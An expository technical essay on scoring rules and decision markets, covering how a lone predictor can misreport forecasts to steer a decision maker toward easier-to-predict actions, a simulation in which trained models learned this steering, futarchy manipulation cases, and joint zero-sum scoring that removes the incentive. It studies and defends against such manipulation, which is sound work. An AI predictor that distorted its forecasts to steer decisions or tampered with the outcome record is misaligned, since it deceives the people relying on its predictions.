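The theorem about the max rule assumes one predictor, a deterministic choice and a symmetric scoring rule. Dropping any of these assumptions can avoid the theorem's result, but each option has an additional requirement.

An asymmetric score can reward success more than failure, so that T increases with p. Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule does this. The decision maker must then specify which outcomes are good and, if there are many outcomes, how good each one is. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the decision maker wants the action with the highest average value, a single expert's score can strictly reward honesty about that average but not about other features of the chosen action's distribution. A water utility could learn a project's average value this way, but it could not give the expert a strict incentive to report the chance of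 a disaster honestly.

Choosing the action at random isn't enough to make the predictor honest, though it means the outcome may test a lie. Suppose the decision maker takes the better-looking action nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, and still uses the logarithmic rule. In the first example, honesty has an expected score of 0.9 × (−0.693) + 0.1 × (−0.562) = −0.680. Reporting 0.2 for action 1 lowers the predictor's expected score when the decision maker takes that action, but raises the overall expected score to −0.598. The decision maker also has to give extra weight to scores from actions it rarely takes.

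With two predictors, the decision maker can score each one relative to the other. Scoring each one separately for its own accuracy does not help. If both report 0.2 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, each expects a score of −0.562. A predictor who persuaded the decision maker to take action 1 would expect at most −0.693, so neither has a reason to correct the report on action 1. Hudson's joint score subtracts the other predictor's score from each predictor's own, so when both are honest, the extra 0.131 from the action that is easier to predict cancels out.

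The theorem also depends on the decision maker learning nothing about the actions it rejects. Della Penna lists proxy outcomes among the remedies. These are substitute results that don't depend on which action the decision maker takes.

### Good forecasts and bad decisions

A company may not notice that its predictor is steering it. If it faced the decision in the first example a hundred times, it would take action 2 every time, read a forecast of 0.25 and see about 25 successes. The forecasts would look accurate, although an honest predictor would have led to about 50 successes.

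Hudson found this pattern in a small simulation. Models that learned only to raise their own scores became the most accurate about the chosen action. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Hudson explains that the errors reinforce themselves, because the worse a model's prediction for an action is, the more the model gains by steering the decision maker away from that action, and the less often an outcome corrects the prediction.

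People don't always exploit the same opportunity. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) hired online workers to trade on what would happen if someone drew a ball from each of two urns. The workers knew whether each urn held 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. Workers trading alone distorted prices to influence which urn the decision maker used, but only when the choice followed the prices exactly or very closely. The manipulation disappeared when the experimenters added a second trader.

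The result for lone traders fits the theory, though their motive was slightly different. The two kinds of urn were equally predictable, so traders gained by steering the choice towards the urn whose starting price was less accurate. The result for pairs is weaker evidence that manipulation is rare in practice, because the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and paid about $2.40 on average, whereas a professional adviser would have far more time and far more money at stake.

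The most direct check is to try some of the rejected actions. If the company took action 1 ten times against the predictor's advice, it would succeed about five times on average. If the reported 0.2 were correct, five or more successes would occur only about 3% of the time. But poor forecasts for rejected actions do not prove steering, because an honest predictor may know less about actions that nobody takes, and even a quasi-strictly proper mechanism allows errors about them. The company also needs to check whether correcting the forecast would have changed its decision.

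## Earlier remedies: random choice, payment by results and decision markets

A decision maker can design the mechanism so that it sometimes tries actions it would otherwise reject. In Chen and colleagues' version, the company reads the predictor's table, gives every action a nonzero probability and draws one at random. It then scores the row for that action and divides the score by the action's probability. A forecast that had a one-in-ten chance of being tested therefore has its score multiplied by ten.

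They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant picks some questions more often than others, students will neglect the rest. Students have reason to prepare equally for all the questions only if every question might be graded and the less likely ones count for proportionally more.

### Why dividing by the probability works

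Let d(a) be the probability that the company draws action a. The row that the predictor reports for that action is p(a), the row it believes is q(a), and S is a strictly proper rule. The predictor's expected score is

Σ d(a) × S(p(a), q(a)) / d(a) = Σ S(p(a), q(a)), summed over all actions a.

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor expects the same total as if the company took every action and scored every row. It therefore gains nothing by changing which action the company favours. Each row's expected score is highest when the predictor reports that row honestly, so the honest table is the single best report.

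In Othman and Sandholm's example, two actions have success chances of 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose the company chooses at random, with a 99% chance of picking the action predicted more likely to succeed. Under the quadratic rule without the constant, 2p(o) − Σp², an honest predictor expects to score 0.5 from action 1 and 0.625 from action 2, for a total of 1.125. Reporting 0.2 for action 1 still makes action 2 the favourite, but it lowers the expected score from action 1 to 0.32 and the total to 0.945.

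The cancellation requires every d(a) to be above zero, a property called full support. Chen and colleagues prove that a market in which many experts report in turn also requires full support. If the final table gives wind no chance of being drawn, the argument about Ann and Ben applies.

With a single expert, there are a few exceptions, but they aren't useful. If the company adds 0.25 to the squared-error score, a report of exactly 0.5 for wind earns zero whatever happens. Testing wind wouldn't change the expert's score, so the company can safely rule it out after that report. But it must still give wind some chance of being chosen after a report of 0.49 or 0.01. Chen and colleagues show that exceptions are always this isolated, because any table that lets the company skip an action has another arbitrarily close to it that doesn't.

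The experts only have to trust that every action will have some chance of being chosen. They don't need to know the probabilities in advance, so the company can read the final table before it decides how strongly to favour the best action.

### What random choice costs

Random choice sometimes forces the company to take an action it believes is bad. With two actions and a 1% chance of drawing the worse one, its chance of success falls only from 0.5 to 0.4975. With twenty rejected actions at 1% each, it takes the best one 80% of the time. If one of the rejected actions would certainly bankrupt the company, the chance of bankruptcy over a hundred such decisions is 63%.

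It may also be hard to believe that a decision maker will go through with the draw. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a project manager choosing between two software developers. The manager has to be willing to hire the slower one at random, and the paper concedes that this is not credible, because managers prefer faster developers. If the experts expect the manager to ignore an unwelcome draw, they also expect nobody to test what they said about the slower developer, and the incentive to lie returns. The problem is worst for catastrophic actions, which a decision maker has the best reasons to refuse. (Drawing only from acceptable actions is possible with competing predictors.)

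The size of the payments is another problem. In the example above, an honest predictor receives about 0.505 when the company draws action 1. When it draws action 2, the predictor receives −12.5 if the action succeeds and 87.5 if it fails. The company can shift both figures by adding a constant before it divides, but they stay 100 apart. Scaling all the payments down would narrow the gap but also shrink the penalty for lying.

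Chen and colleagues (2011) show that the decision maker's worst-case loss in a market grows without limit as the smallest probability of choosing an action approaches zero. They therefore base the probabilities on the budget. Suppose that the market opens at 0.5 for both actions and closes at 0.5 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, and that the company pays for the improvement in the forecasts. The most it could owe for action 2 is 0.375, before dividing by the probability of choosing that action. It must therefore choose action 2 at least 3.75% of the time with a budget of 10, or 0.375% of the time with a budget of 100, and it gives the remaining probability to the best action. If the closing forecasts are right, the average payment is 0.125 in both cases, so a company with a larger budget can take fewer bad actions without paying more on average.

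A predictor that learns from its scores also needs many decisions to detect the benefit of honesty. In the 99% example, the standard deviation of an honest predictor's score is about 7.5, while lying lowers the score by 0.18 per decision on average. It would take about 7,000 decisions for the standard error of the average score to fall to half of that loss. A person can work out the incentive from the formula, but a model trained by trial and error has to encounter the rare draws. If those draws had a probability of one in a trillion, the theorem would still hold, but in practice the model would never encounter one.

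### Paying more for success

A single predictor can also be paid partly by results, which lets the decision maker take the best action every time. Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule scores only the reported chance of success, p, for the action taken. It pays 1 − (1 − p)² if the action succeeds and −p² if it fails, which is the squared-error score plus a bonus of 1 for success. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

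q[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)².

Once the action is fixed, the predictor does best by reporting the action's true chance of success, p = q, which earns q². Since q² rises with q, the predictor also wants the decision maker to take the action most likely to succeed. No false report can therefore earn more than an honest one, so the rule is quasi-strictly proper. In the running example, an honest report earns 0.25, while steering the decision maker to action 2 earns at most 0.0625.

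The bonus must be at least 1. With a bonus of c, the honest curve is −q(1 − q) + cq. Its slope is 2q − 1 + c, which is negative near q = 0 if c is less than 1. No finite bonus is enough for the logarithmic rule, because the slope of its curve falls without limit as q approaches zero.

Chen and colleagues extend the idea to more outcomes by asking the expert to recommend one action and predict only what will follow from it. The decision maker then takes that action. Suppose that a convex function G describes the decision maker's preferences, giving higher numbers to the distributions the decision maker prefers. The recipe that turns a convex function into a proper scoring rule then gives an honest expert an expected score equal to the value of G for the recommended action. The expert therefore recommends the action that the decision maker would like best, without needing to know what the decision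 maker prefers.

An investor might rank projects by their average return minus the variance, which is the average squared distance from the average. This ranking comes from a convex function, and the recipe turns it into a payment in which the expert receives the actual return minus the squared error of its forecast of that return. Suppose solar returns 0 or 2 with equal chances, and wind always returns 0.5. An honest expert expects 1 − 1 = 0 from recommending solar and 0.5 from recommending wind, so it recommends wind, as this cautious investor would want.

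Chen and colleagues also prove that convexity is necessary. The highest reward an expert can expect from recommending an action, over all the forecasts it might give, is a convex function of that action's distribution, because it is the maximum of a set of linear functions. If no convex function matches the decision maker's ranking of distributions, there is a pair of distributions for which the decision maker prefers one but the expert can expect at least as much reward from the other. Ranking by expected value meets the condition because linear functions are convex.

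The expert's pay depends on what happens after the decision maker takes the recommended action. Della Penna describes a score that works even if the decision maker ignores the recommendation, as long as some outside fact shows what following it would have been worth. For example, the weather shows whether advice to carry an umbrella was good even if nobody carried one, but there is no such fact in the energy case.

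### What one expert can be made to reveal

The investor's payment would lead the expert to give bad advice to a company that cares only about the average return. The expert would recommend wind because it is easier to predict, even though solar has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. Because of this kind of conflict, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove, a company seeking the highest expected utility, or average value, can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its average value. They call a score a proper decision scoring rule if the expert can do no better than to recommend the best action and predict its results honestly.

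To see why, suppose that two distributions have the same expected utility, but an honest expert expects a higher score from the first. If the second became very slightly better, the company would prefer it, but the expert would still recommend the first. An honest expert's expected score must therefore depend only on expected utility. Every mixture of the two distributions also has the same expected utility, so the honest curve is flat between them and the expert has no incentive to distinguish them.

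In the water utility's case, action Y had a 50% chance of a good result, 49% of a middling one and 1% of a disaster. A forecast of 70%, 27% and 3% has the same average value to the utility, 0.40, so an expert could report three times the true chance of disaster without losing anything. With only two outcomes, the average value determines the whole distribution, so Othman and Sandholm's rule can reward the full forecast for the action taken.

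Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper decision scoring rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, an expert who reports p effectively buys 2p shares for a total of p², and each share pays 1 if the project succeeds. The price of each additional fraction of a share rises as the expert buys more, reaching p when the expert holds 2p shares. An expert who believes that the chance of success is 0.5 buys one share for 0.25 and no more, because further shares would cost more than they are worth. The company learns the project's value from how many shares the expert buys, and owning shares makes the expert want the project to succeed.

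When there are several experts, none can be allowed to hold a position that pays off when the project fails. This rules out short selling, which lets traders in ordinary markets profit from bad news. It also means that the company can't simply pay experts for changing its mind. If one expert's private information changes the company's choice and another's doesn't, but both expect the final decision to be worth the same, both must receive the same expected score. Oesterheld and Conitzer see only one way to pay more for useful information, which is to pay for what it was worth before anyone knew its content. These results assume that each expert's information could support any view of the actions, and they can fail if the company knows beforehand what kind of information an expert can provide.

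### Who has to judge what

In an online discussion of an early version of the joint scoring mechanism, Hudson and Oesterheld disagreed about whether payment by results requires the decision maker to write down a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a value. Hudson argued that not needing one was the main advantage of scoring predictors against each other. If people could specify such a function correctly, he said, they could train an AI to maximise it directly and wouldn't need predictions.

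Oesterheld replied that payment by results does not need a formula either. The predictor can submit a full table, the decision maker can choose whichever action looks best, and afterwards someone only has to judge how good the actual outcome was. Joint scores do not require the decision maker to rate any outcome, but they do require comparing whole distributions, which are enormous for real decisions.

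Hudson thought it safer for people to see the possible consequences and choose for themselves than to let a formula effectively choose, since a formula can leave out something bad. Oesterheld pointed out that people can choose from the table under either method, so this favours neither. He also worried that having people judge distributions gives predictors more room to deceive them. A predictor would look for actions whose distributions look good to people, and people make systematic mistakes about risk. He expected people to judge single outcomes much better.

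Oesterheld is right that nobody has to write the formula in advance, but the rating still has to be a number on a consistent scale, because the predictor weighs possible ratings by their probabilities. A decision maker choosing from a table only has to rank the actions. The ratings must also agree with the choices. If a company picks cautiously from the table but later pays in proportion to profit, the predictor has a reason to make a risky project look safe. Joint scores avoid that mismatch because no rating enters the predictors' pay. They don't resolve Oesterheld's worry about large distributions, and neither side offered experimental evidence on which judgements people make better.

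Oesterheld did accept two advantages of the joint mechanism. It can reveal the full outcome distribution for the chosen action, and it can serve preferences that don't come from a convex function. He also suggested an alternative in which one predictor recommends and another forecasts.

### Markets that choose an action

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. The decision maker opens one prediction market for each action, takes the action with the best forecast when trading ends, and cancels all trades in the other markets. Hanson later called government by such markets futarchy.

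In one common design for a prediction market, traders take turns changing a public forecast. Each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, so a trader who makes the forecast more accurate can expect a profit. If trading can't affect the event, this works well for traders who consider only their current trade. But a trader who plans to trade again may mislead the others first and then profit by correcting the forecast.

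When the markets also determine the action, even a trader who makes a single trade may want to lie. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a company is choosing between solar and wind, and the market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two fifths for wind. The last trader believes that solar's chance is one third and agrees with the forecast for wind. If the trader honestly corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the trader corrects solar but also says that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar. The trader then expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic rule for improving the solar forecast, and the company gets a one-third chance of profit instead of two fifths.

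This manipulation works only if the manipulator trades last. A later trader could restore wind to two fifths, which would make the company choose wind, and would expect to earn 0.32 by doing so.

A second manipulation from Othman and Sandholm's work survives later trading. The market prices two actions at 0.8 and 0.2, and their true chances of success are 0.8 and 0.75. Let the market use the asymmetric rule with all payments halved. A trader who honestly raises action 2 to 0.75 leaves action 1 in front and earns nothing. If the trader instead raises action 2 to just above 0.8, the company takes it, and the trader expects to earn about

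½ × (0.55² − 0.05²) = 0.15.

The new forecast is slightly too high, but it is much closer to the truth than 0.2 was. A later trader who lowered it to 0.75 would earn nothing, because the choice would switch back to action 1, whose price was already right. Traders can profit only by lowering the price while keeping it above 0.8. The company ends up with a 0.75 chance of success when it could have had 0.8.

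The same asymmetric rule would keep a single predictor from steering the decision, but it fails in the market because each trader's pay also depends on how bad the previous forecast was, which can differ between actions. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes each trade honest in a market that follows the max rule. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still says that using markets to make real decisions is generally a hard problem, and cites their manipulation result.

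Random choice repairs these incentives in the same way as for a single predictor. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, turned the divided scores into contracts that people can buy and sell. A contract on solar pays out only if the company draws solar and solar makes a profit, and the payout is 1 divided by the probability of drawing solar. If that probability is 80%, the contract pays 1.25. A trader who gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit values the contract at 0.8 × 2/3 × 1.25, which is also two thirds.

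Buyers pay at the start and get no refund if the company draws another action. The expected profit is the same as with divided scores, but individual gains and losses can differ. The company never has to collect money from traders who did badly, because the purchase price already covers the most they can lose. It must still take bad actions sometimes. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a market combines everyone's information when what a trader knows about solar is also relevant to wind, and these contracts don't resolve that question.

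### When information arrives after the price

Recent arguments about futarchy concern a distortion that can arise even if nobody tries to influence the decision. In 2025, the blogger Dynomight described an example with two coins in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy contracts on each coin, and the coin with the higher contract price is flipped. Its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and buyers of the other coin's contracts get their money back.

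Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on B can be worth more. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund, but if they discover that it always lands heads, the buyer wins. The price therefore reflects how B would do in the cases where the market chooses it, which are mostly cases where B is likely to land heads.

Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix this if the market cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. The proof uses the Ann and Ben argument, with two traders who disagree only about the cases where bets are cancelled. The argument doesn't apply under full support, for the same reason as before.

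In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased but says this happens only if new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. Bolton Bailey ran the coin example as a real market, with B's nature revealed a day before the close. Traders first priced B far above A, but by the close the prices correctly reflected which coin was better.

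One reader objected to Dynomight that traders overpay only while their bids don't make the action the market's top choice, since nobody wants to pay too much for a bet that will go ahead. If so, the market still picks the best action, and only the prices of unlikely actions are unreliable. A variant in which the market closes at a random time is a counterexample. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that trading ends and an equal chance that B's nature is revealed. Before either happens, a fair price for B is about 74 cents, because the revelation is as likely to come first as the close. If trading ends first, the market flips B, which has a 59% chance of heads, when it should have flipped A. Buyers of B lose on average in that case, but their gains when the revelation comes first offset those losses.

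For this variant, Hanson proposes holding a separate market just before each moment when the decision could be made, with "wait" as a third option beside the two coins. More generally, he recommends announcing decisions shortly before they happen and letting people with inside information trade. The bias can't arise if every predictor already knows everything anyone will know by the time the decision is made, as the definitions for competing predictors assume. It can return if the decision maker knows something the predictors don't, because the choice then reveals information.

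*Decision Selection Bias*, another post on Hanson's blog, gives an example in which a board decides whether to keep a chief executive using facts that traders don't have. Traders' estimates for each choice then favour keeping the executive, even though the company would do better without the executive according to the best information traders have. The example is a deliberate worst case, and the post's other plots suggest that such reversals are rare. The post also proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the policy changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept, arguing that randomly keeping the current policy does much less harm than randomly changing it.

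That proposal sacrifices less than full support does, but it doesn't solve the steering problem. The random rejections test only forecasts about keeping the current policy. If a trader gets a good proposal rejected by understating its value, nobody tries it, so the false forecast is never tested. According to the post, estimates for adopting a proposal may still be biased.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that no payment scheme can both make prices reflect what traders know about causes and let the decision maker act on that knowledge. This fits the earlier impossibility results if the decision maker always follows the prices. Random choice with full support is a partial exception, because the decision maker can act on the prices most of the time.

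Some organisations already let such markets allocate money. In 2025 the cryptocurrency network Optimism used conditional markets to rank 23 candidates for grants and funded the top five. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines a version that compares the price of an organisation's token if a proposal passes with its price if the proposal fails. It describes ways for a proposal's author to push the first price above the second without creating matching value for the token's holders. Its remedies include human reviewers who screen proposals before trading starts, so the market would need someone in charge.

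## Scoring predictors against each other

Random choice makes the decision maker take some bad actions, and payment by results requires someone to rate the outcome. A decision maker who can put the same question to two or more predictors can avoid both problems. It takes one action, waits for the outcome, and pays each predictor according to how much better its prediction for that action scored than the others' predictions. Hudson proved that if all the predictors know the true distributions and the decision maker uses the optimistic-max rule, it takes a* in every equilibrium.

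### The joint zero-sum score

Let S be a symmetric strictly proper rule, such as the logarithmic or the quadratic rule. Two predictors submit tables p₁ and p₂, the decision maker takes action a, and outcome o occurs. Predictor 1 receives

J₁ = S(p₁(a), o) − S(p₂(a), o)

and predictor 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign. With n predictors, each one's score is compared with the average of the others:

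Jᵢ = S(pᵢ(a), o) − Σ S(pⱼ(a), o) / (n − 1), summed over every other predictor j.

With n predictors, each one's joint score is its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The joint scores always add up to zero, because each predictor's own score is added once and subtracted n − 1 times with a weight of 1/(n − 1). Suppose three predictors give an action chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the true chance is 0.5. Under the quadratic rule, their expected joint scores are 0.05, 0.035 and −0.085. The predictor who said 0.4 was wrong but has a positive expected score, because the other two were further off on average.

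The formula is about twenty years older than its use in decisions. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, compared each forecaster's payment with the average payment to all the others, with multiparty bets and fixed-budget surveys in mind. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, included the forecaster's own payment in the average, which multiplies every joint score by (n − 1)/n and changes nobody's best report. Both papers use the score for events that forecasts don't influence, because it makes the payment scheme finance itself. Hudson uses it because it also removes a predictor's reason to steer the decision.

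The payment has to be the difference between the scores, not a prize for whoever scores higher. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* models forecasters who want to beat a rival and finds that they should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 0.7 chance, and one of them reports 0.7. If the other also reports 0.7, they are certain to tie, but if it reports 0.75, it wins the prize whenever the event occurs, which is 70% of the time. Under the joint quadratic score, the same exaggeration lowers its expected score by 0.0025.

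Since the scores cancel, the company pays nothing overall, and predictors who all report honestly earn nothing, so people might refuse to take part. Kilgour and Gerchak allow for an outside subsidy to each forecaster. The conference version of Hudson's paper adds a more general term, h(p₋ᵢ), which can be any function of the other predictors' reports. It could be a flat fee of five dollars, or a bonus that grows as the other predictors' tables get closer to each other. A predictor can't change this amount by changing its own table, so its best responses and every equilibrium stay the same.

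The extra term must not depend on the action taken. If the company paid everyone a bonus of 1 whenever it chose wind, each predictor would have a reason to make favorable predictions about wind. From here on, h is zero, as in Hudson's proofs.

### Why honesty pays and steering doesn't

The joint score works through two separate effects, one on what a predictor reports about an action once the choice is fixed and one on which action is chosen.

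With the action fixed at a, predictor 1's report affects S(p₁(a), o) but not S(p₂(a), o). Because S is strictly proper, predictor 1's best row for a is the honest one, whether or not its rival reported honestly.

To see why steering gains nothing, it helps to split an expected score into two parts. Let

E(p, q) = S(q, q) − S(p, q)

be the expected score that a predictor loses by reporting p when the truth is q. It is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. Under the quadratic rule it is (p − q)² for a yes-or-no event. An expected score is then S(q, q), which depends only on how predictable the action is, minus the predictor's error. Both predictors face the same action, so S(q, q) appears in both scores and cancels. Predictor 1's expected joint score is

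E(p₂(a), q(a)) − E(p₁(a), q(a)).

Scoring the predictors against each other cancels the convex term that made a lone predictor favour predictable actions, so the expected score depends only on the predictors' errors. If the rival is honest, then whichever action the decision maker takes, predictor 1 expects a score of zero if its prediction for that action is honest and a negative score if it is false.

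Suppose that two actions have true chances of success of 0.4 and 0.3, and that one of the two predictors is honest. The other reports 0.41 for action 2, and the decision maker believes it and takes that action. If the decision maker scored each predictor separately by the logarithmic rule, exaggerating would raise the exaggerator's expected score from −0.673 to −0.637. An outcome with a chance of 0.3 is easier to predict than one with a chance of 0.4, and this raises the score by more than the small error lowers it. The honest predictor also benefits from the easier action, with an expected score of −0.611. The joint score subtracts this from the exaggerator's −0.637, which leaves the exaggerator with −0.026.

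The same cancellation protects the decision maker from predictors who want to hurt their rivals by making the outcome harder to predict, because a less predictable action lowers everyone's accuracy score equally.

A predictor can still benefit from changing the action if its rival's forecast for the new action is wrong. When everyone knows the truth, this helps the decision maker, because it puts false forecasts to the test. If the rival is honest but less well informed, the incentive to steer the decision returns. Under a joint score, any forecast that one predictor can profit from correcting was made by another predictor, who loses by the correction. Decision markets lack this safeguard, because traders can also profit from correcting an opening forecast that the company supplied.

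Boeken and colleagues propose a related remedy for a single forecaster: scoring a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the distribution that actually results. A one-off decision has only a single outcome, which doesn't supply such an estimate. The squared distance (p − q)² contains q², whereas the average of any score based on one yes-or-no outcome is linear in q. An honest rival solves this problem, because if p₂(a) equals q(a), predictor 1's joint score is on average exactly minus its own error.

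Both effects also assume that the predictors can't influence the record of the outcome. A company would break this assumption if it asked an AI system to judge whether a project the system had recommended succeeded. Della Penna calculates that if a predictor's report can shift the probabilities of what gets recorded by at most ε, and the record can change its score by at most L, then the advantage of honesty over a given lie shrinks by at most 2Lε. Under the joint quadratic score for two predictors, L is at most 2. An influence of one percentage point could therefore eliminate an advantage of up to 0.04, and only misreports of more than 0.2 would be certain to lower the predictor's expected score.

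### The first example with two predictors

In Othman and Sandholm's example, where the true chances are 0.5 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, a lone predictor gained by reporting 0.2 for action 1. Now suppose two predictors, A and B, receive the joint version of the same logarithmic score. The decision maker follows the optimistic-max rule, so it judges each action by the more favourable of the two reports.

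| A's reports (action 1, action 2) | B's reports | Action taken | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If both are honest, each expects a score of zero, and neither can do better. If only A misreports action 1 as 0.2, as before, the decision maker still takes that action because B honestly reports 0.5. A's false report is then scored against the outcome, and A loses 0.223 on average.

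If both predictors report 0.2, the decision maker takes the worse action, and both still expect a score of zero. But these reports are not an equilibrium, because either predictor can raise its expected score to 0.223 by reporting the truth about action 1, which leads the decision maker back to that action. Under separate scores, neither predictor had a reason to make this correction.

Exaggeration fails in a similar way. If A alone reports 0.6 for action 2, the decision maker takes that action and A expects to lose 0.253 to B. If both report 0.6, each expects zero, but either can expect to gain 0.253 by going back to 0.25. The decision maker would still take action 2 because of the other's report.

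The further a lie is from the truth, the more a competing predictor gains by correcting it. Hudson describes patients in intensive care who have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A lone predictor scored for accuracy truthfully reports the 90% but claims that extra care would raise the risk, so the hospital withholds the care. Suppose two predictors scored by the joint logarithmic rule both claim a 95% chance of death with care. If one reports the true 20% instead, the hospital provides care and that predictor expects to gain 1.91.

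### Why every equilibrium leads to a*

With two or more predictors, the combination of the joint score and the optimistic-max rule is quasi-strictly proper. It is an equilibrium for every predictor to report honestly, and in every equilibrium the decision maker takes a* and all the predictors report honestly about a*.

The claim about honest reporting follows from the formula for errors. If the other predictors are honest, their errors are zero, and a predictor's expected joint score is minus its own error on whichever action the decision maker takes. Reporting honestly therefore gives it an expected score of zero, the highest it can get. When every predictor is honest, all the tables are accurate, so the decision maker takes a*.

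The proof that rules out bad equilibria uses a lemma that every predictor's expected score is zero in every equilibrium. With two predictors, each can guarantee itself a score of zero by copying the other's whole table, because the two rows for the chosen action are then identical. Each predictor's expected score in equilibrium must therefore be at least zero, since otherwise it would do better by copying. The two scores add up to zero, so neither expected score can be above zero.

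With three or more predictors, copying one of them isn't safe. In the example with reports of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, a predictor who switched from 0.4 to 0.2 would expect −0.045. An honest table is safe because its own error is zero on every action, so its expected joint score is the average error of the others, which can't be negative. Again everyone expects at least zero in equilibrium, and since the scores sum to zero, each predictor expects exactly zero. This version of the argument requires the predictors to know the truth, whereas a predictor with only one rival can copy it without knowing anything.

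Given the lemma, we can show that a set of reports is not an equilibrium by finding any predictor that could expect a positive score by changing its table.

In equilibrium, no table contains a row that is more attractive to the decision maker than q(a*), the true distribution for the target action, or that would win a tie against it. If one did, the optimistic-max rule would select some action a′ because of such a row. The row would have to be false, since the true distribution for a′ is no better than q(a*). Any other predictor could then write the truth in its own row for a′. The decision maker would still take a′ because of the exaggerated row, and the truthful predictor's expected score would be the average error of the others, which is greater than zero. This is how one predictor earned 0.253 when both had reported 0.6.

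Suppose that some predictor's row for a* looks worse than the truth. Another predictor can then report a* honestly. The previous step showed that nothing in any table looks better than the truth about a*, so this one honest row is enough to make the decision maker take a*. The outcome then tests the false row, and the honest predictor again expects a positive score. This is how one predictor earned 0.223 when both had reported 0.2. So no row for a* can look worse than the truth in equilibrium.

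For a yes-or-no event, a report on a* that is neither better nor worse than the truth must be the truth. With more outcomes, such a report can be false, because a decision maker may like two different distributions equally, as the water utility did when two forecasts had the same average value. Hudson's assumption of strict preferences excludes these cases, but the joint score handles them without it. The decision maker takes a*, and a predictor with a false but equally attractive row can replace it with the truth without changing the choice. Its error then falls to zero and its expected score rises, so the false row can't be part of an equilibrium.

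The true distribution for a* is therefore an upper limit on every row in every table and a lower limit on the rows for a*. So every table must give the true distribution for a*, and its rows for other actions can be wrong but cannot exceed that limit. In the example, every predictor must report exactly 0.5 for action 1 and at most 0.5 for action 2. The decision maker could apply the max rule to any single table and still take a*.

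Reading the reports optimistically keeps an action selected when one predictor exaggerates its prospects, while another predictor profits from correcting the exaggeration. It also lets a single honest report get an action selected when every other predictor has understated its prospects. Some other decision rules also lead to a*, under further conditions.

The reward for correcting another predictor shrinks as the number of predictors grows. If one of eleven predictors exaggerates and loses 0.253, each of the ten honest ones gains 0.025. The proof requires only that this gain be positive, but the incentive to expose a single dishonest predictor is strongest when there are two predictors.

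Equilibrium also considers only one predictor changing its table at a time. But a group that changes its tables together can't raise its expected total score either, if the predictors outside it are honest. Each of those predictors expects at least zero, and all the scores sum to zero, so the group can expect at most zero in total, which it would already get by being honest. A group that includes every predictor can't gain either, since its total is always zero.

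That argument only works if the predictors share the same beliefs. Chun and Shachter prove that if the members of a group disagree and at least one predictor is outside the group, the members can coordinate false reports that raise their total score whatever the outcome. Suppose there are three predictors, and one believes the chosen action has a 0.2 chance of success while another believes it has a 0.8 chance. If these two both report 0.5 instead, their combined joint quadratic score rises by 0.09 whether the action succeeds or fails. This case falls outside the earlier theorem's assumptions.

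### How wrong the other rows can be

The upper bound limits how far predictors can overrate a rejected action. The theorem sets no lower bound, so a predictor loses no score by underrating action 2 as long as nobody takes it. But Hudson points out that a sufficiently bad report on a rejected action gives the other predictors a chance to exploit it.

In the running example, suppose both predictors report 0.5 for action 1, truthfully, and 0.05 for action 2, whose true chance is 0.25. If one of them raised its report for action 2 to 0.51, the decision maker would take action 2, and both predictors would be wrong about it. Under the logarithmic rule, the predictor that said 0.51 has an expected score of −0.703 before subtraction, and the other has −0.787. Exaggerating therefore gains the first predictor 0.084, so the original reports were not an equilibrium.

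The cheapest report that gets the decision maker to take action 2 is one just above 0.5. Its error is just over

0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.131.

A rival's report r for action 2 leaves an opening if its error is larger than this, which happens when

0.25 × ln r + 0.75 × ln(1 − r) < −0.693.

The solution is r below about 0.08. In every equilibrium of the example, both predictors therefore report exactly 0.5 for action 1 and a value between about 0.08 and 0.5 for action 2. Conversely, every pair of tables within those limits is an equilibrium if the decision maker breaks ties in favour of action 1.

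Under the quadratic rule, the same exaggeration has an error of just over (0.5 − 0.25)² = 0.0625. A report below the truth has an error of at most 0.0625, because even a report of zero is only 0.25 away. So the quadratic rule doesn't limit how far the predictors can understate action 2's chance of success, and both could claim that it never succeeds.

The next table gives the lowest report for action 2 that can survive in equilibrium under each rule when action 1's chance is 0.5.

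| True chance for action 2 | Lowest report, logarithmic rule | Lowest report, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.401 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.305 | 0.30 |
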